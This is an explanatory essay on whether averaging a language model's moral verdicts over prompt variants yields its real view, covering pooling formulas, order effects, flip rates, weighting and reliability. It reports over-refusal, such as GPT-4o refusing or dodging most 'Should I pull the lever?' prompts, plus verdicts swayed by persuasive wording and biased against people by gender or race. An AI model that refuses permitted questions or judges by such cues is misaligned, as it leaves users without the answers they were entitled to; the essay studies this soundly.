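# Averaging a language model's moral verdicts over prompt variants: is the average the model's view?

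## What does it mean to average a model's moral verdicts?

Large language models often change their answer to a moral question when only its wording, the order of its options or the reply format changes. Researchers commonly respond by averaging over prompt variants, which means asking the question in many forms and averaging the answers. Many then take the contested step of reporting the average as the model's moral belief, preference or value.

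This small example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic. A nurse sees a colleague give a patient the wrong dose. The patient is unharmed, and the colleague begs the nurse to keep quiet. A researcher presents the case to a model in four forms and records the probability of each answer.

| Form of the question | Answer that means "report" | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| Which would you do? (A) I report the error. (B) I say nothing. | A | 0.90 |
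| Which would you do? (A) I say nothing. (B) I report the error. | B | 0.35 |
| Do you prefer reporting the error over saying nothing? | yes | 0.80 |
| Do you prefer saying nothing over reporting the error? | no | 0.55 |

The average probability of "report" is (0.90 + 0.35 + 0.80 + 0.55) / 4 = 0.65.

Each form of the question is a *prompt variant*, the model's answer to it is a *verdict*, and the 0.65 is a *pooled score*. A *stance* is the position on the nurse's dilemma that the pooled score might estimate, if the model has one. The top two rows differ only in which option comes first, so they are a *flip pair*. In both, the model favours whichever option is at A (0.90, then 0.65). The cause may be *position bias*, a pull toward an option because of its place on the page, or a preference for the letter A. The pair alone is not enough to show which.

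### How a model gives a verdict

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, appends it to the text and repeats. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) explains that the variation between one reply and the next comes from the selection step, which is governed by a setting called temperature. At temperature 1 the model draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most probable one. At temperature 0 the model in the example would always answer "report" to three of the four forms and "say nothing" to the other, so the pooled score would be 0.75 instead of 0.65.

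A researcher can find the probability of a verdict in two ways. The first is to read it from the probabilities the model computes before it outputs a token. Wasson and colleagues did this with pairs of moral violations labeled 1 and 2, taking the probabilities of the two digits and rescaling them to add up to one. This left out little, because the two digits together held at least 98% of the probability, on average, in every model. The second way is to send the same prompt many times and count the verdicts. Counting introduces *sampling noise*, the variation between repeated answers to exactly the same prompt.

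Reading the probabilities directly requires access that companies do not always give and a model that answers without reasoning first. Wasson and colleagues had to leave out Anthropic's Claude because it does not expose these probabilities, and they switched off reasoning in the other models because they could not extract the probabilities after a model had reasoned. Researchers cannot use this design with some newer models. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, users cannot disable that model's reasoning, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature among the settings that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores. With models like these, researchers can only count finished answers, and the reasoning that leads to each answer may differ between runs.

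The form of the reply also affects the verdict. A *forced choice* allows only the listed options, with no way to abstain or declare a tie, while free text lets the model hedge. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) gave eight models up to 105 short moral stories in six languages and asked for replies ranging from a free sentence to a single letter. About 99% of the single-letter replies took a side, compared with 85% of the free sentences. The remaining free sentences took both sides, added conditions or took no position. So a forced choice presumably turns some hedges into verdicts, which then count in the average like any others.

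Prompts can be varied in several ways. A paraphrase changes the wording of the story or the question. Other variants reorder the answer options or replace the labels A and B with other marks. Huang and colleagues used pairs such as Z for "I oppose what Elsa did" and W for "I support what Elsa did". A variant can also reverse the question's polarity by asking whether an act was wrong instead of whether it was right, so that the same judgment calls for the opposite answer.

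When a question takes a numerical answer, the response scale can also be varied. In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) gave models a questionnaire that scores people on five kinds of moral concern, such as care, fairness and loyalty. They ran it once with ratings from 1 (lowest) to 6 (highest) and once with the scale reversed. They then converted the reversed ratings back and averaged the two runs for each model that had passed the questionnaire's attention check on both scales. One model, Qwen3-8B, passed the check with 99% probability on the normal scale but only 30% on the reversed one, which suggests that it was following the digits rather than their labels.

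How far such changes move verdicts, and whether every one of them really leaves the moral question alone, are matters of their own.

### The marginal action likelihood

The standard formula for the pooled score dates from 2023, when Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, defined what they called the marginal action likelihood. Let $x$ be a scenario, $a$ one of the possible actions, and $Z$ a set of question forms. Let $z(x)$ be the scenario in form $z$, and let $c(a)$ be the set of all replies that express a choice of $a$. Then

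$$P(a \mid Z(x)) \;=\; \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z \in Z}\;\sum_{s \in c(a)} p\big(s \mid z(x)\big).$$

The inner sum adds the probabilities of all outputs that express the same choice, such as "A", "I would choose A" and a repetition of the option in full. The outer sum adds the results for all the prompt forms, and dividing by the number of forms gives the average, as in the nurse example. When the probabilities are unavailable, the share of sampled replies that express $a$ replaces the inner sum.

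Weighting every form equally is a choice. The general definition gives each form a weight $p(z)$, which could reflect how often people ask in that form. Scherrer and colleagues thought such a distribution hard to establish, left the choice of weights to the analyst, and warned that different weights can lead to different conclusions.

The present practice comes from a survey called MoralChoice, for which researchers built the measure. The survey has 687 easy scenarios, in which one action is clearly better, such as braking for a pedestrian, and 680 dilemmas, in which neither action is clearly better, such as a dying mother's request for help with suicide. GPT-4 drafted the easy scenarios, and three annotators checked that each one was easy. For the dilemmas, the researchers started with 100 handwritten ones, expanded the set with an older OpenAI model, and then pruned it. They gave every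 scenario to 28 models in six forms, using three templates (choose A or B, repeat the preferred option word for word, answer yes or no to a comparison) with the actions in both orders. They sampled each form five times for the easy scenarios and ten times for the dilemmas, so each model gave about 61,000 answers.

Some models declined to answer. The researchers told them not to reply that a language model cannot make moral choices, and discarded any invalid answers that remained. When a form produced no valid answers, they entered 0.5, so a refusal could count in the average as an even split.

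In the easy scenarios, most models put most of their probability on the commonsense action. In the dilemmas, most stayed close to an even split, but a handful, including GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, leaned clearly one way, at roughly 80 to 20 on average. Those models are several generations old, so the result is now of historical interest, but the method is still used.

Scherrer and colleagues also saw that a pooled score near the middle can come from uncertainty within each question form or from disagreement between forms. They separated the two using entropy, a measure of uncertainty that runs from 0 bits for a certain answer to 1 bit for an even split between two answers. In the nurse example, the pooled score of 0.65 has an entropy of 0.93 bits, while the average entropy of the four individual forms is 0.78 bits. The remaining 0.15 bits come from disagreement between the forms. A model that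 gave 0.65 on every form would have the same pooled score but no such remainder. In the survey, three small OpenAI models looked uncertain even about easy scenarios. The entropy breakdown showed that they answered each form confidently but contradicted themselves from form to form. Small models from Google and the BigScience project were consistent across forms but uncertain within each.

### The method since 2023

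Later researchers have reused the measure, the scenarios or both. Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *From Stability to Inconsistency*, applied the action likelihood to 1,079 new dilemmas with six options each, but they summed over rephrasings, whereas the 2023 formula averages over them. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, ran MoralChoice with both option orders and averaged the two.

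The closest repetition is *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026). It tested 22 models on 302 of the MoralChoice dilemmas, using the original three templates, both orders and ten repetitions, which gave 60 answers per scenario from each model. For 19 of the 22 models, the median probability of the rule-breaking action was below 0.5, and newer releases from most companies favored the rule more strongly than older ones. Most current models favor one action over the other, whereas most models from 2023 had probabilities near 0.5.

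Sauter and Schirmer describe the measure as invariant to question form. This is right in a narrow sense, because the score uses all six forms and so does not depend on which one a researcher picks, but it still depends on which six forms are included.

### Three readings of the number

The strongest interpretation of the nurse model's 0.65 is that it estimates an underlying view. On this interpretation, the model has a stance, each form measures it with some distortion, and averaging cancels the distortions. Much of the literature is written in these terms. The title of the 2023 paper refers to beliefs "encoded" in models, and Jotautaitė and colleagues hoped that a fuller set of questions would support more confident statements about the values that models "truly represent". This interpretation assumes that models already have fairly stable moral preferences, an assumption that Shaw and colleagues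 spell out in order to challenge it.

A more modest reading treats 0.65 as a summary of how the model tends to answer. If we pick one of the four forms at random and put it to the model once, the chance of "report" is 0.65. This follows from arithmetic and does not assume that the model has an inner view. This reading is also closer to the wording of Scherrer and colleagues, who define their measure as the likelihood of a choice under a randomly selected question form. Andersen and Dichas explicitly claim no more than this. They could not tell which direction of the rating scale came closer to a model's actual profile, and they do not claim that the average comes closer than either. They wanted a score that does not depend on the scale's direction. The summary's weakness is that it describes answers to real users only if they ask in roughly the same ways as these forms.

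Or the average may largely reflect the choice of questions. If the researcher had used only the forms that mention reporting first, the score would have been 0.85. With only the other two forms, it would have been 0.45, and the model would have appeared to lean toward silence. A balanced set avoids this problem, but the researcher still has to choose which factors to balance. Few surveys vary the number of options, which Jotautaitė and colleagues found can matter. GPT-4o rarely chose the action that expressed sanctity when it was given several actions, but endorsed that action comparatively often when asked about it alone. A pooled score for sanctity would therefore depend on how many questions of each type it included.

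Wasson and colleagues asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, for every pairing of seven moral principles, in twelve sets of questions. Averaging each model's probabilities over the twelve sets produced a clear ranking of the principles for four of the five models, with physical harm the worst and disloyalty the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. This result does not carry over directly to the nurse example, because the twelve sets came from six groups of different stories, each in two orders. The averaging therefore mixed different moral questions as well as different forms of the same question. A model may have good reason to rank principles differently when the stories differ, but not when only the order does.

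These readings can overlap. An average always summarizes the model's answers, and it always depends partly on the questions. Even researchers who balance their questions carefully may not treat the average as an estimate of the model's stance. Huang and colleagues, who give opposite wordings and both option orders equal weight, call the result an operational score and "not pure judgment". Only the estimate reading could turn out false, because it has implications beyond the answers that were averaged. If the nurse model has a stance near 0.65, a different but equally fair set of forms should give about the same number, and that number should help predict what the model says and does in cases outside the set. The following sections test the estimate reading.

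## Which prompt changes leave the moral question the same, and how far do verdicts move?

An average over prompt variants can estimate a model's stance on a moral question only if the question is the same in every variant. Suppose a nurse must decide whether to report a colleague's error. Swapping the order of "I report the error" and "I say nothing" doesn't change the question. But if the colleague becomes the nurse's brother, a model can switch to favoring silence without contradicting itself, because many people think family ties affect what a person ought to do. Averaging the verdicts from those two versions would mix answers to different questions.

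Sauter and Schirmer based their study of context on this distinction. They used GPT-4o to generate up to three altered versions of each MoralChoice dilemma. In one dilemma, a gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The consequentialist version adds that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. The emotional version adds a recording of the hostages screaming, and the relational version replaces the hostages with "your family". The two available actions are worded the same in every version.

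The researchers averaged over question forms and option orders within each version, then subtracted the base version's pooled score from the altered version's. They thus treated format effects as noise and measured the effect of context, which could be a reason to change the verdict. In nearly all 22 models, the added context made the rule-breaking action more likely, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. In a small survey, the answers of 132 people shifted in the same direction, by about 12 points for the relational versions, 11 for the emotional and 8 for the consequentialist.

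It is still hard to separate changes in formatting from changes that add a moral reason. Making the hostages family changes what the agent may owe them, and mentioning further crimes adds a fact. The screams add little beyond what a reader could have guessed, so someone who thinks vividness should not count might treat them as formatting. The human survey cannot settle this, because people also respond to things that are not reasons. Wasson and colleagues cite evidence that human moral judgments shift with the order of the scenarios and the wording of the question.

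Sauter and Schirmer also acknowledge that they did not test morally irrelevant changes for comparison, so any extra clause might have produced part of the 5 to 15 point shifts. But the shifts share a direction, and irrelevant additions should push verdicts both ways, so extra wording probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tests a model without first settling which reasons are good, by checking how its verdicts change as a relevant feature grows. The test, called monotonicity, allows the verdict to stay the same or change at some threshold as the stakes rise along a single scale, but not to go back and forth. A model could coherently advise the nurse to overlook a twofold overdose and report a tenfold one, but not to report both and overlook a fivefold one.

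### Labels, order and punctuation

Changes to labels, order and punctuation seem least likely to carry moral information. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, tested them on the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas in which a driverless car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. The groups differ in features such as number, species, age and gender. Kazuhiro Takemoto had earlier given language models these dilemmas with the options labeled "Case 1" and "Case 2", and inferred their preferences from their choices. Oh and Demberg repeated the experiment with 50,000 dilemmas and a small open model, Llama 2 7B, and found nearly the same preferences as Takemoto. When they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", the preferences almost entirely reversed.

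The cause was partly the model, which almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer when the options were labeled with letters. It was also partly the dilemmas, because Takemoto's procedure had placed the options unevenly. Where the groups differed in size, for example, the option that saved more people was Case 1 about three times in four. A model that always picked the first option would therefore seem to favor saving more people, and one that always picked the second would seem to favor saving fewer. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) makes the general point that an apparent difference in values cannot be interpreted if an equivalent format would reverse it.

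Oh and Demberg then balanced the placement and gave four open models sixteen forms of each dilemma. Llama 2 7B never made the same choice on all sixteen, and the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, did so on 12.6% of dilemmas. These figures sound worse than they are, because agreement across all sixteen forms is a strict standard. A model that gave its usual verdict 90% of the time, independently on each form, would give that verdict on all sixteen only about 19% of the time (0.9^16). The models also ran at a temperature of 0.6, so some verdicts would have changed even if the prompt had not.

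Oh and Demberg's results are more informative for pairs of groups that differed in only one of six features. The 70B model's verdicts changed between forms in an average of 16% of cases for choices between humans and pets, and 22% for choices between more lives and fewer. The averages were 59% for age and for fitness, and 70% for gender. The verdicts were fairly steady where most people see a strong reason to choose one way, and depended much more on the format where many people would deny that there is any such reason.

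Two of the sixteen forms probably changed the question. The original prompt asked which case was better "for autonomous driving". Oh and Demberg's "personal" variant, which they ran with both sets of labels and treated as a minor adjustment, asked which was better "for you". A question about what is better for the respondent can reasonably get a different answer from one about how cars should behave. In the 70B model's choices between humans and pets, the personal wording changed 31% of verdicts, while using new separators, replacing the instruction with a question, and swapping the two cases each changed only 4% to 7%. But a large effect does not prove that the question has changed, since printing "Case 2" above "Case 1", a layout change with no moral content, changed 54% of the same verdicts.

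### Retelling the story

People who ask a model for moral advice usually tell a story rather than offer two labeled options, and the same events can be told in many ways. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 stories posted between January and March 2025 on "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong. Four models judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, and could also answer that they needed more information.

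Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote each story in eleven ways. Three were surface edits, which removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as a remark about warm weather. Two changed the narration. One kept the first person but dropped the forum's slang, and the other told the story in the third person, about "the main person". The remaining six added persuasive cues, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

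Each model judged each original story three times and each rewritten version once. Of the 129,156 verdicts on rewritten versions, 12.4% were flips, meaning they differed from the most common of the three verdicts on the original. The last column of the table gives the share of original stories that did not get the same verdict all three times.

| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasive cues | Identical runs disagree |
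|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the last column as a noise floor of 4% to 13%, and conclude that the 7.5% for surface edits falls largely within it. The comparison is too generous to the models, because three runs have more chances to disagree than one new run has to depart from their majority. Suppose a model wavers between two verdicts on a story, giving them with probabilities $p$ and $q = 1 - p$. Then

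$$P(\text{three runs disagree}) = 3pq, \qquad P(\text{a fourth run departs from the majority}) = pq\,(1 + 4pq).$$

The second probability is between one third and two thirds of the first. With a disagreement rate of 8.3%, sampling noise alone should therefore flip about 3% to 5.5% of verdicts, but surface edits flipped 7.5%. For GPT-4.1, noise should flip at most 2.6%, but surface edits flipped 7.3%. Surface edits probably move a few verdicts in every hundred. The variation between prompt variants that remains after subtracting sampling noise is the *form spread*.

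Some of the surface edits may have removed details that matter to the verdict. In one story about body image, the deleted sentence gave the narrator's age, height and weight, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten stories and agreed that every one preserved the core conflict. But one found unintended changes in 19% and the other in 8%, and their agreement about which stories had such changes was no better than chance.

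The point-of-view changes had a much larger effect, far more than sampling noise could explain. For 37.9% of the stories, verdicts held steady under surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva infer that models treat the narrator's perspective as a clue to the social situation. That may be right, but their experiment also changed the question and the labels. For the original stories, the prompt asked whether the poster was "the asshole" and offered the forum's own labels. For the retold stories, the labels referred to who was "at fault", and a person can be at fault in a quarrel without being an asshole. The 24.3% therefore combines the effects of all three changes, and the design cannot separate them.

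The researchers acknowledge that even a rewrite meant to preserve the content can change how much agency or intent a story implies. A neutral retelling can also remove the narrator's tone, which may have shown remorse or contempt.

They do not expect verdicts to stay the same when they add persuasive cues, since some cues add evidence, such as "They've done this kind of thing before" about the other person. Other cues are harder to classify. One narrator had questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which gave her anxiety. Three of the four models initially blamed no one, but three of the four blamed him after the rewrite replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". The events had not changed, but he now sounded less willing to doubt himself. That might reasonably count against him if the verdict is about his character, but not if it is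 only about what he did.

### Ambiguous cases move most

Flips were most common on stories where a model's verdicts already varied from run to run. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva put 200 of the original stories to each model fifteen times and measured the spread of its verdicts with entropy, scaled from 0 for complete agreement to 1 for an even spread over all five answers. They used the first run as the reference for counting flips and the other fourteen to calculate entropy, so that no answer was used in both measures. At an entropy of 0.05, the predicted chance of a flip was 15% to 25%, depending on the model. At 0.4, it was 35% to 55%. The correlation between entropy and flips ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek in the paper's main results, though its abstract gives a range of 0.37 to 0.71.

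How often a verdict flipped also depended on its type. Verdicts that blamed the other party flipped 8.9% of the time, compared with 29.8% for those that blamed the narrator and 50.6% for those that blamed everyone. For verdicts that blamed no one, the paper gives 54.0% in one place and 30.2% in another. Overall, 58% of flips changed whether the narrator was to blame at all.

A model's flip rate therefore depends partly on the dilemmas used. The same model should flip more often on a set chosen for its difficulty, like the ambiguous half of MoralChoice, than on a set of clear cases. Flip rates count only changes of verdict, whereas pooled scores built from probabilities also reflect shifts that leave the verdict unchanged. A shift in probability from 0.52 to 0.48 can flip a model's most likely answer, while a much larger shift from 0.95 to 0.60 does not.

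This may also explain why some results look more favorable. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could still identify the morally relevant features of a situation after the researchers added irrelevant details, distracting text or earlier chat. The additions affected the format and level of detail of the answers more than their moral content. Verdicts could still flip often in hard cases, because a model may identify the same considerations each time but reach different verdicts when they are closely balanced.

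### Changing the instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied the instructions while leaving the story alone. The standard prompt asked for a verdict and then an explanation. On 100 unedited stories, reversing that order flipped 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions into the system prompt (a message the model receives before the user's text) flipped 22.5%. Across 1,200 original and rewritten stories, agreement between these structured protocols was only 67.6%. The models differed sharply, with moving the instructions flipping 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude's.

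Neither change adds moral evidence, and the researchers conclude that the choice of protocol matters more than any other factor they tested. How much more is uncertain because of how they chose the stories for the protocol test. They sorted the stories by GPT-4.1's verdicts and drew equal numbers from four categories. In the full collection, more than half of all verdicts blamed the other party, which was the most stable category. The protocol sample therefore had a larger share of unstable cases than the full collection, which was used for the 7.5% and 24.3% figures.

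A third alternative removed the instructions, so that the model saw only the story. The share of verdicts blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 55% of verdicts differed from those under the standard prompt. Part of that 55% is measurement error, because another model had to convert each reply into one of the five verdicts, and it matched two human raters only 48% and 56% of the time. Without instructions to judge, the models also tended to offer support and practical advice. That is a different task from assigning blame, so removing the instructions changes more than the wording of the question.

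Letting models reason before answering made their verdicts only slightly more consistent. Claude 3.7 gave the same verdict under all three structured protocols on 69.2% of the sample with extended reasoning and 67.8% without it. DeepSeek's reasoning model did so on 61.3%, and its standard model on 58.6%. These models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may gain more from reasoning.

Training can make verdicts steadier on one task without making them steadier on another. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports on a model trained on moral arguments that it had scored itself. The training roughly halved the share of its MoralChoice verdicts that flipped with the order of the options, but its flip rate when comparing pairs of arguments rose from 29.9% to 38.5%.

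### "Should I?" and "Is it morally permissible?"

Some wording changes alter the moral concept in the question. The clearest example is a replication of an experiment on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person into its path. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that an OpenAI reasoning model gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, meaning it more often accepted one death to prevent five.

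Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment with four OpenAI models and then varied the prompt, running each version 100 times. The original trolley prompt read "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and asked for a yes or no and the number of deaths. One variant reversed the order of "Yes or No", one described the scenario instead of naming it, and one asked "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers from the two models that do not reason before answering.

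| Model and dilemma | Original | "No or Yes" | Scenario described | "Morally permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, trolley | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| GPT-4o-mini, trolley | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o, footbridge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, footbridge | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |

GPT-4o's 14% "yes" rate mostly reflects non-answers rather than opposition to pulling the lever. It said "no" only 17% of the time, and in the other 69% of replies it refused or gave no clear answer. Himmelreich attributes the non-answers to the advisory form of "Should I…?", which may trigger the model's safety training. But that cannot be the whole cause, because GPT-4o said "yes" every time to the variant that described the scenario. That variant replaced only the opening sentence, so it presumably still asked "Should I pull the lever?"

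"Should I?" and "Is it morally permissible?" are closely related but strictly different questions. An act is permissible if morality allows it, which leaves open whether the agent ought to do it. A person can consistently think that pulling the lever is allowed but not required, and so answer "yes" when asked if it is permissible but hesitate when asked "Should I?". Saying that one should pull the lever although it is impermissible is contradictory if both words are used in their moral sense. "Should I?" also suggests that the questioner is about to act, which gives a cautious adviser a reason to hold back.

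The difference in meaning between "should" and "permissible" explains little of GPT-4o's behavior on the trolley problem, where it seldom said "no" to any version of the question. It could explain the footbridge answers of GPT-4o-mini, which almost never said that the user should push but called pushing permissible 92% of the time. An average over the four forms would be about 25%, which describes neither answer. But the difference in meaning may not be the reason, because GPT-4o-mini also answered "yes" on the trolley problem when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no". Researchers can avoid this problem by averaging the "should" forms and the "permissible" forms separately, and combining the two scores only if they agree.

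A prompt that names the considerations to weigh can also change the moral question. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), twelve models chose among four options: the two sides of a dilemma, a compromise and a reframed solution. The original prompt listed ethics, feasibility and conflict resolution as criteria to weigh. With a neutral prompt, all twelve chose the compromise or the reframed solution less often. They all chose these two options more often when the prompt stressed conflict resolution than when it was neutral. These shifts are poor evidence of instability, because the models were following the criteria in the prompt.

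Rewording a prompt without changing its concepts can have milder effects. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) examined how a model's decisions changed when the prompt specified the gender or race of a person in the dilemma. It tested four wordings, including "Assume that individual X is…" and "Suppose for a moment that individual X is…". The size of the effect varied with the wording, but under all four, decisions shifted against the person far more often than in their favor.

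Verdicts can also change when the prompt stays the same. Himmelreich found that GPT-4o's rate of "yes" on the original trolley prompt fell from 30% to 14% in nine days, with the same model version and settings. The drop is too large to be sampling noise. Himmelreich suggests that OpenAI may have altered the safety filters around the model. Researchers who test different prompt variants on different days could mistake this drift for an effect of the prompt changes.

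### The weighting problem

Even when every variant is a wording of the same question, researchers have to decide how much each one should count, and weighting them equally is as much a choice as any other. Pollsters can weight their sample to match a definite group of people. Prompts have no such population, because a question can be worded in indefinitely many ways and a study includes only the wordings its researchers thought to write.

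Suppose a model favors an action with probability 0.9 under one wording and 0.2 under another. If eight prompts in ten use the first wording, the pooled score is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76.$$

If only two in ten use it, the score is

$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.34.$$

The model has not changed, but the first score suggests that it supports the action and the second that it opposes it. The score exceeds 0.5 when the first wording makes up more than three sevenths (about 43%) of the prompts. A researcher can produce this effect without deliberately choosing unequal weights. Three paraphrases of the first wording and one of the second, all weighted equally, give 0.725 if paraphrases of the same wording score the same.

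GPT-4o's average answer to the trolley problem ranges from a slight majority for "yes" to near unanimity, depending on which prompts and replies are counted, and each choice has some justification. An equal average over Himmelreich's four forms gives 57% "yes". Counting the original and its reversed-order twin as one form, because they differ only in the order of two words, raises the average to 71%. Keeping all four forms but discarding replies that were neither "yes" nor "no" gives about 74%. Using only the described and "permissible" forms gives 99.5%.

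Weighting prompts by how often people use them would give the average a clearer meaning and would suit a company that wanted to know what its users are told. But the mix of questions presumably differs between products and changes over time, so the average could change even if the model didn't. These weights would also favor free-form requests for advice, where van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models blamed the narrator about a quarter as often as under the standard prompt.

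A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest scores of the forms, so if every form gives a score above 0.5, changing the weights cannot reverse the model's leaning. Reporting the range beside the average lets readers check whether every score is on the same side of 0.5.

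## What does averaging remove, and what does it leave in?

Suppose that the model in the nurse example does have a stance, and let $s$ be the probability of "report" that an undistorted question would produce. Code each answer as 1 for "report" and 0 for "say nothing". The answer to form $j$ on repeat $r$ is then a sum of four parts:

$$y_{jr} = s + b + e_j + n_{jr}.$$

Here $b$ is a bias that all the forms share, $e_j$ is an error specific to form $j$, and $n_{jr}$ is sampling noise. If every form includes the question "Which would you do?" and that phrase makes the model more cautious, the extra caution is part of $b$. Extra caution caused by one odd paraphrase is part of $e_j$.

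Averaging over $k$ forms, with $m$ repeats of each, gives $s + b$ plus the average form error and the average noise. If the form errors are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma_e^2$, and the noise has variance $\sigma_n^2$, the variance of the pooled score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_n^2}{km}.$$

Adding repeats shrinks only the noise term, while adding forms shrinks both terms. Neither changes the bias $b$. Because $s$ and $b$ always appear together, no number of answers to these forms can separate them. To separate them, a researcher has to vary whatever causes the bias, as balanced designs do.

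Suppose a researcher can collect 100 answers, and the probability of "report" has a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.20 across prompt forms. Single answers scatter around their own form's probability with a standard deviation of about 0.43. The last column gives the average's typical (root-mean-square) distance from the stance if all forms also share a bias of 0.10.

| Forms | Repeats of each | Standard deviation of pooled score | Typical error with shared bias |
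|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Repeating a single prompt 100 times gives a precise estimate of the model's answer to that prompt, but the prompt may be unrepresentative. Going from 20 prompt variants to 100 reduces the error only a little, because most of the remaining error is bias that the variants share. Reading the model's answer probabilities directly removes the sampling noise, but not the shared bias or the error from the choice of variants.

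Real models' answers also tend to vary more between wordings than between repeats of the same wording. On questions with a correct answer, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared pairs of answers to the same wording with pairs of answers to different wordings. In 11 of 12 settings, the answers differed more often when the wording changed. On one test, Qwen-3 8B gave different answers 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% of the time when it changed.

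Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern with moral stories. When a model answered an identical prompt three times in a free sentence, its three judgments disagreed in 2.5% of cases. Changing which term the question named, such as "right" instead of "wrong", moved the score by at least half the scale in 8% of comparisons for free-sentence answers and 27% for single-letter answers. The measures differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

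### Forms that err together

Dividing the form variance by $k$ is correct only if the errors are independent. Twenty forms by one researcher are likely to have habits in common, such as the same opening instruction or the same pair of labels. Suppose each error has variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$. The variance of their sum contains $k$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $k(k-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $k^2$ gives the variance of their mean:

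$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right].$$

With $\sigma = 0.3$, $\rho = 0.4$ and $k = 20$, the standard deviation of the mean is about 0.20, compared with 0.07 if the errors were independent. Adding more such forms could not bring it below about 0.19. The twenty forms reduce the standard deviation about as much as 2.3 independent ones would, and no number of them could reduce it more than 2.5 independent ones would.

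The correlated part of these errors is the shared bias $b$, now treated as varying from one moral question to the next. A researcher who looks only at how the forms differ on one question will miss it, because it shifts all their scores together. In this example, the twenty scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.23 around their own mean, and the usual formula would give a standard error of 0.05, about a quarter of the true figure.

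New forms therefore help most when their errors have different causes. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave two personality questionnaires to 13 small open models that were playing assigned characters. For each item, they combined five versions each of the character description, the instruction, the item and the answer symbols, which produced 625 prompts meant to be equivalent. In most models, changing the instruction or the symbols changed the answers more than paraphrasing the item or the character description did. Averaging over paraphrases alone would leave those larger effects in the shared bias.

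Schwager and colleagues suggest that averaging over all 625 prompts would remove the artifacts, though they did not test this. They never reversed the order of the answer options. If a model tends to favor whichever end of the scale comes first, that bias is present in all 625 prompts and remains in their average.

### Why a reliable average can be wrong

Psychologists measure the consistency of a test by its *reliability*, the share of the variance in its scores that is not error. For a moral survey, let $\tau^2$ be the variance between questions in the scores they would get from unlimited forms, and let $\sigma^2$ be the error variance of a single form. One form has reliability $R_1 = \tau^2/(\tau^2 + \sigma^2)$. Averaging $k$ forms with independent errors divides $\sigma^2$ by $k$, which leads to the Spearman–Brown formula:

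$$R_k = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/k} = \frac{kR_1}{1 + (k-1)R_1}.$$

If a single form has a reliability of 0.3, the average of ten forms has a reliability of $3/3.7 = 0.81$. Reaching 0.90 takes 21 forms, and 0.95 takes 45.

Single prompts can be fairly unreliable even on ordinary tests. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, estimated how hard multiple-choice questions were for language models, using different combinations of wording and option order. A single combination had a reliability of at most 0.65 for every model. By the formula, averaging four combinations would raise a reliability of 0.65 to 0.88.

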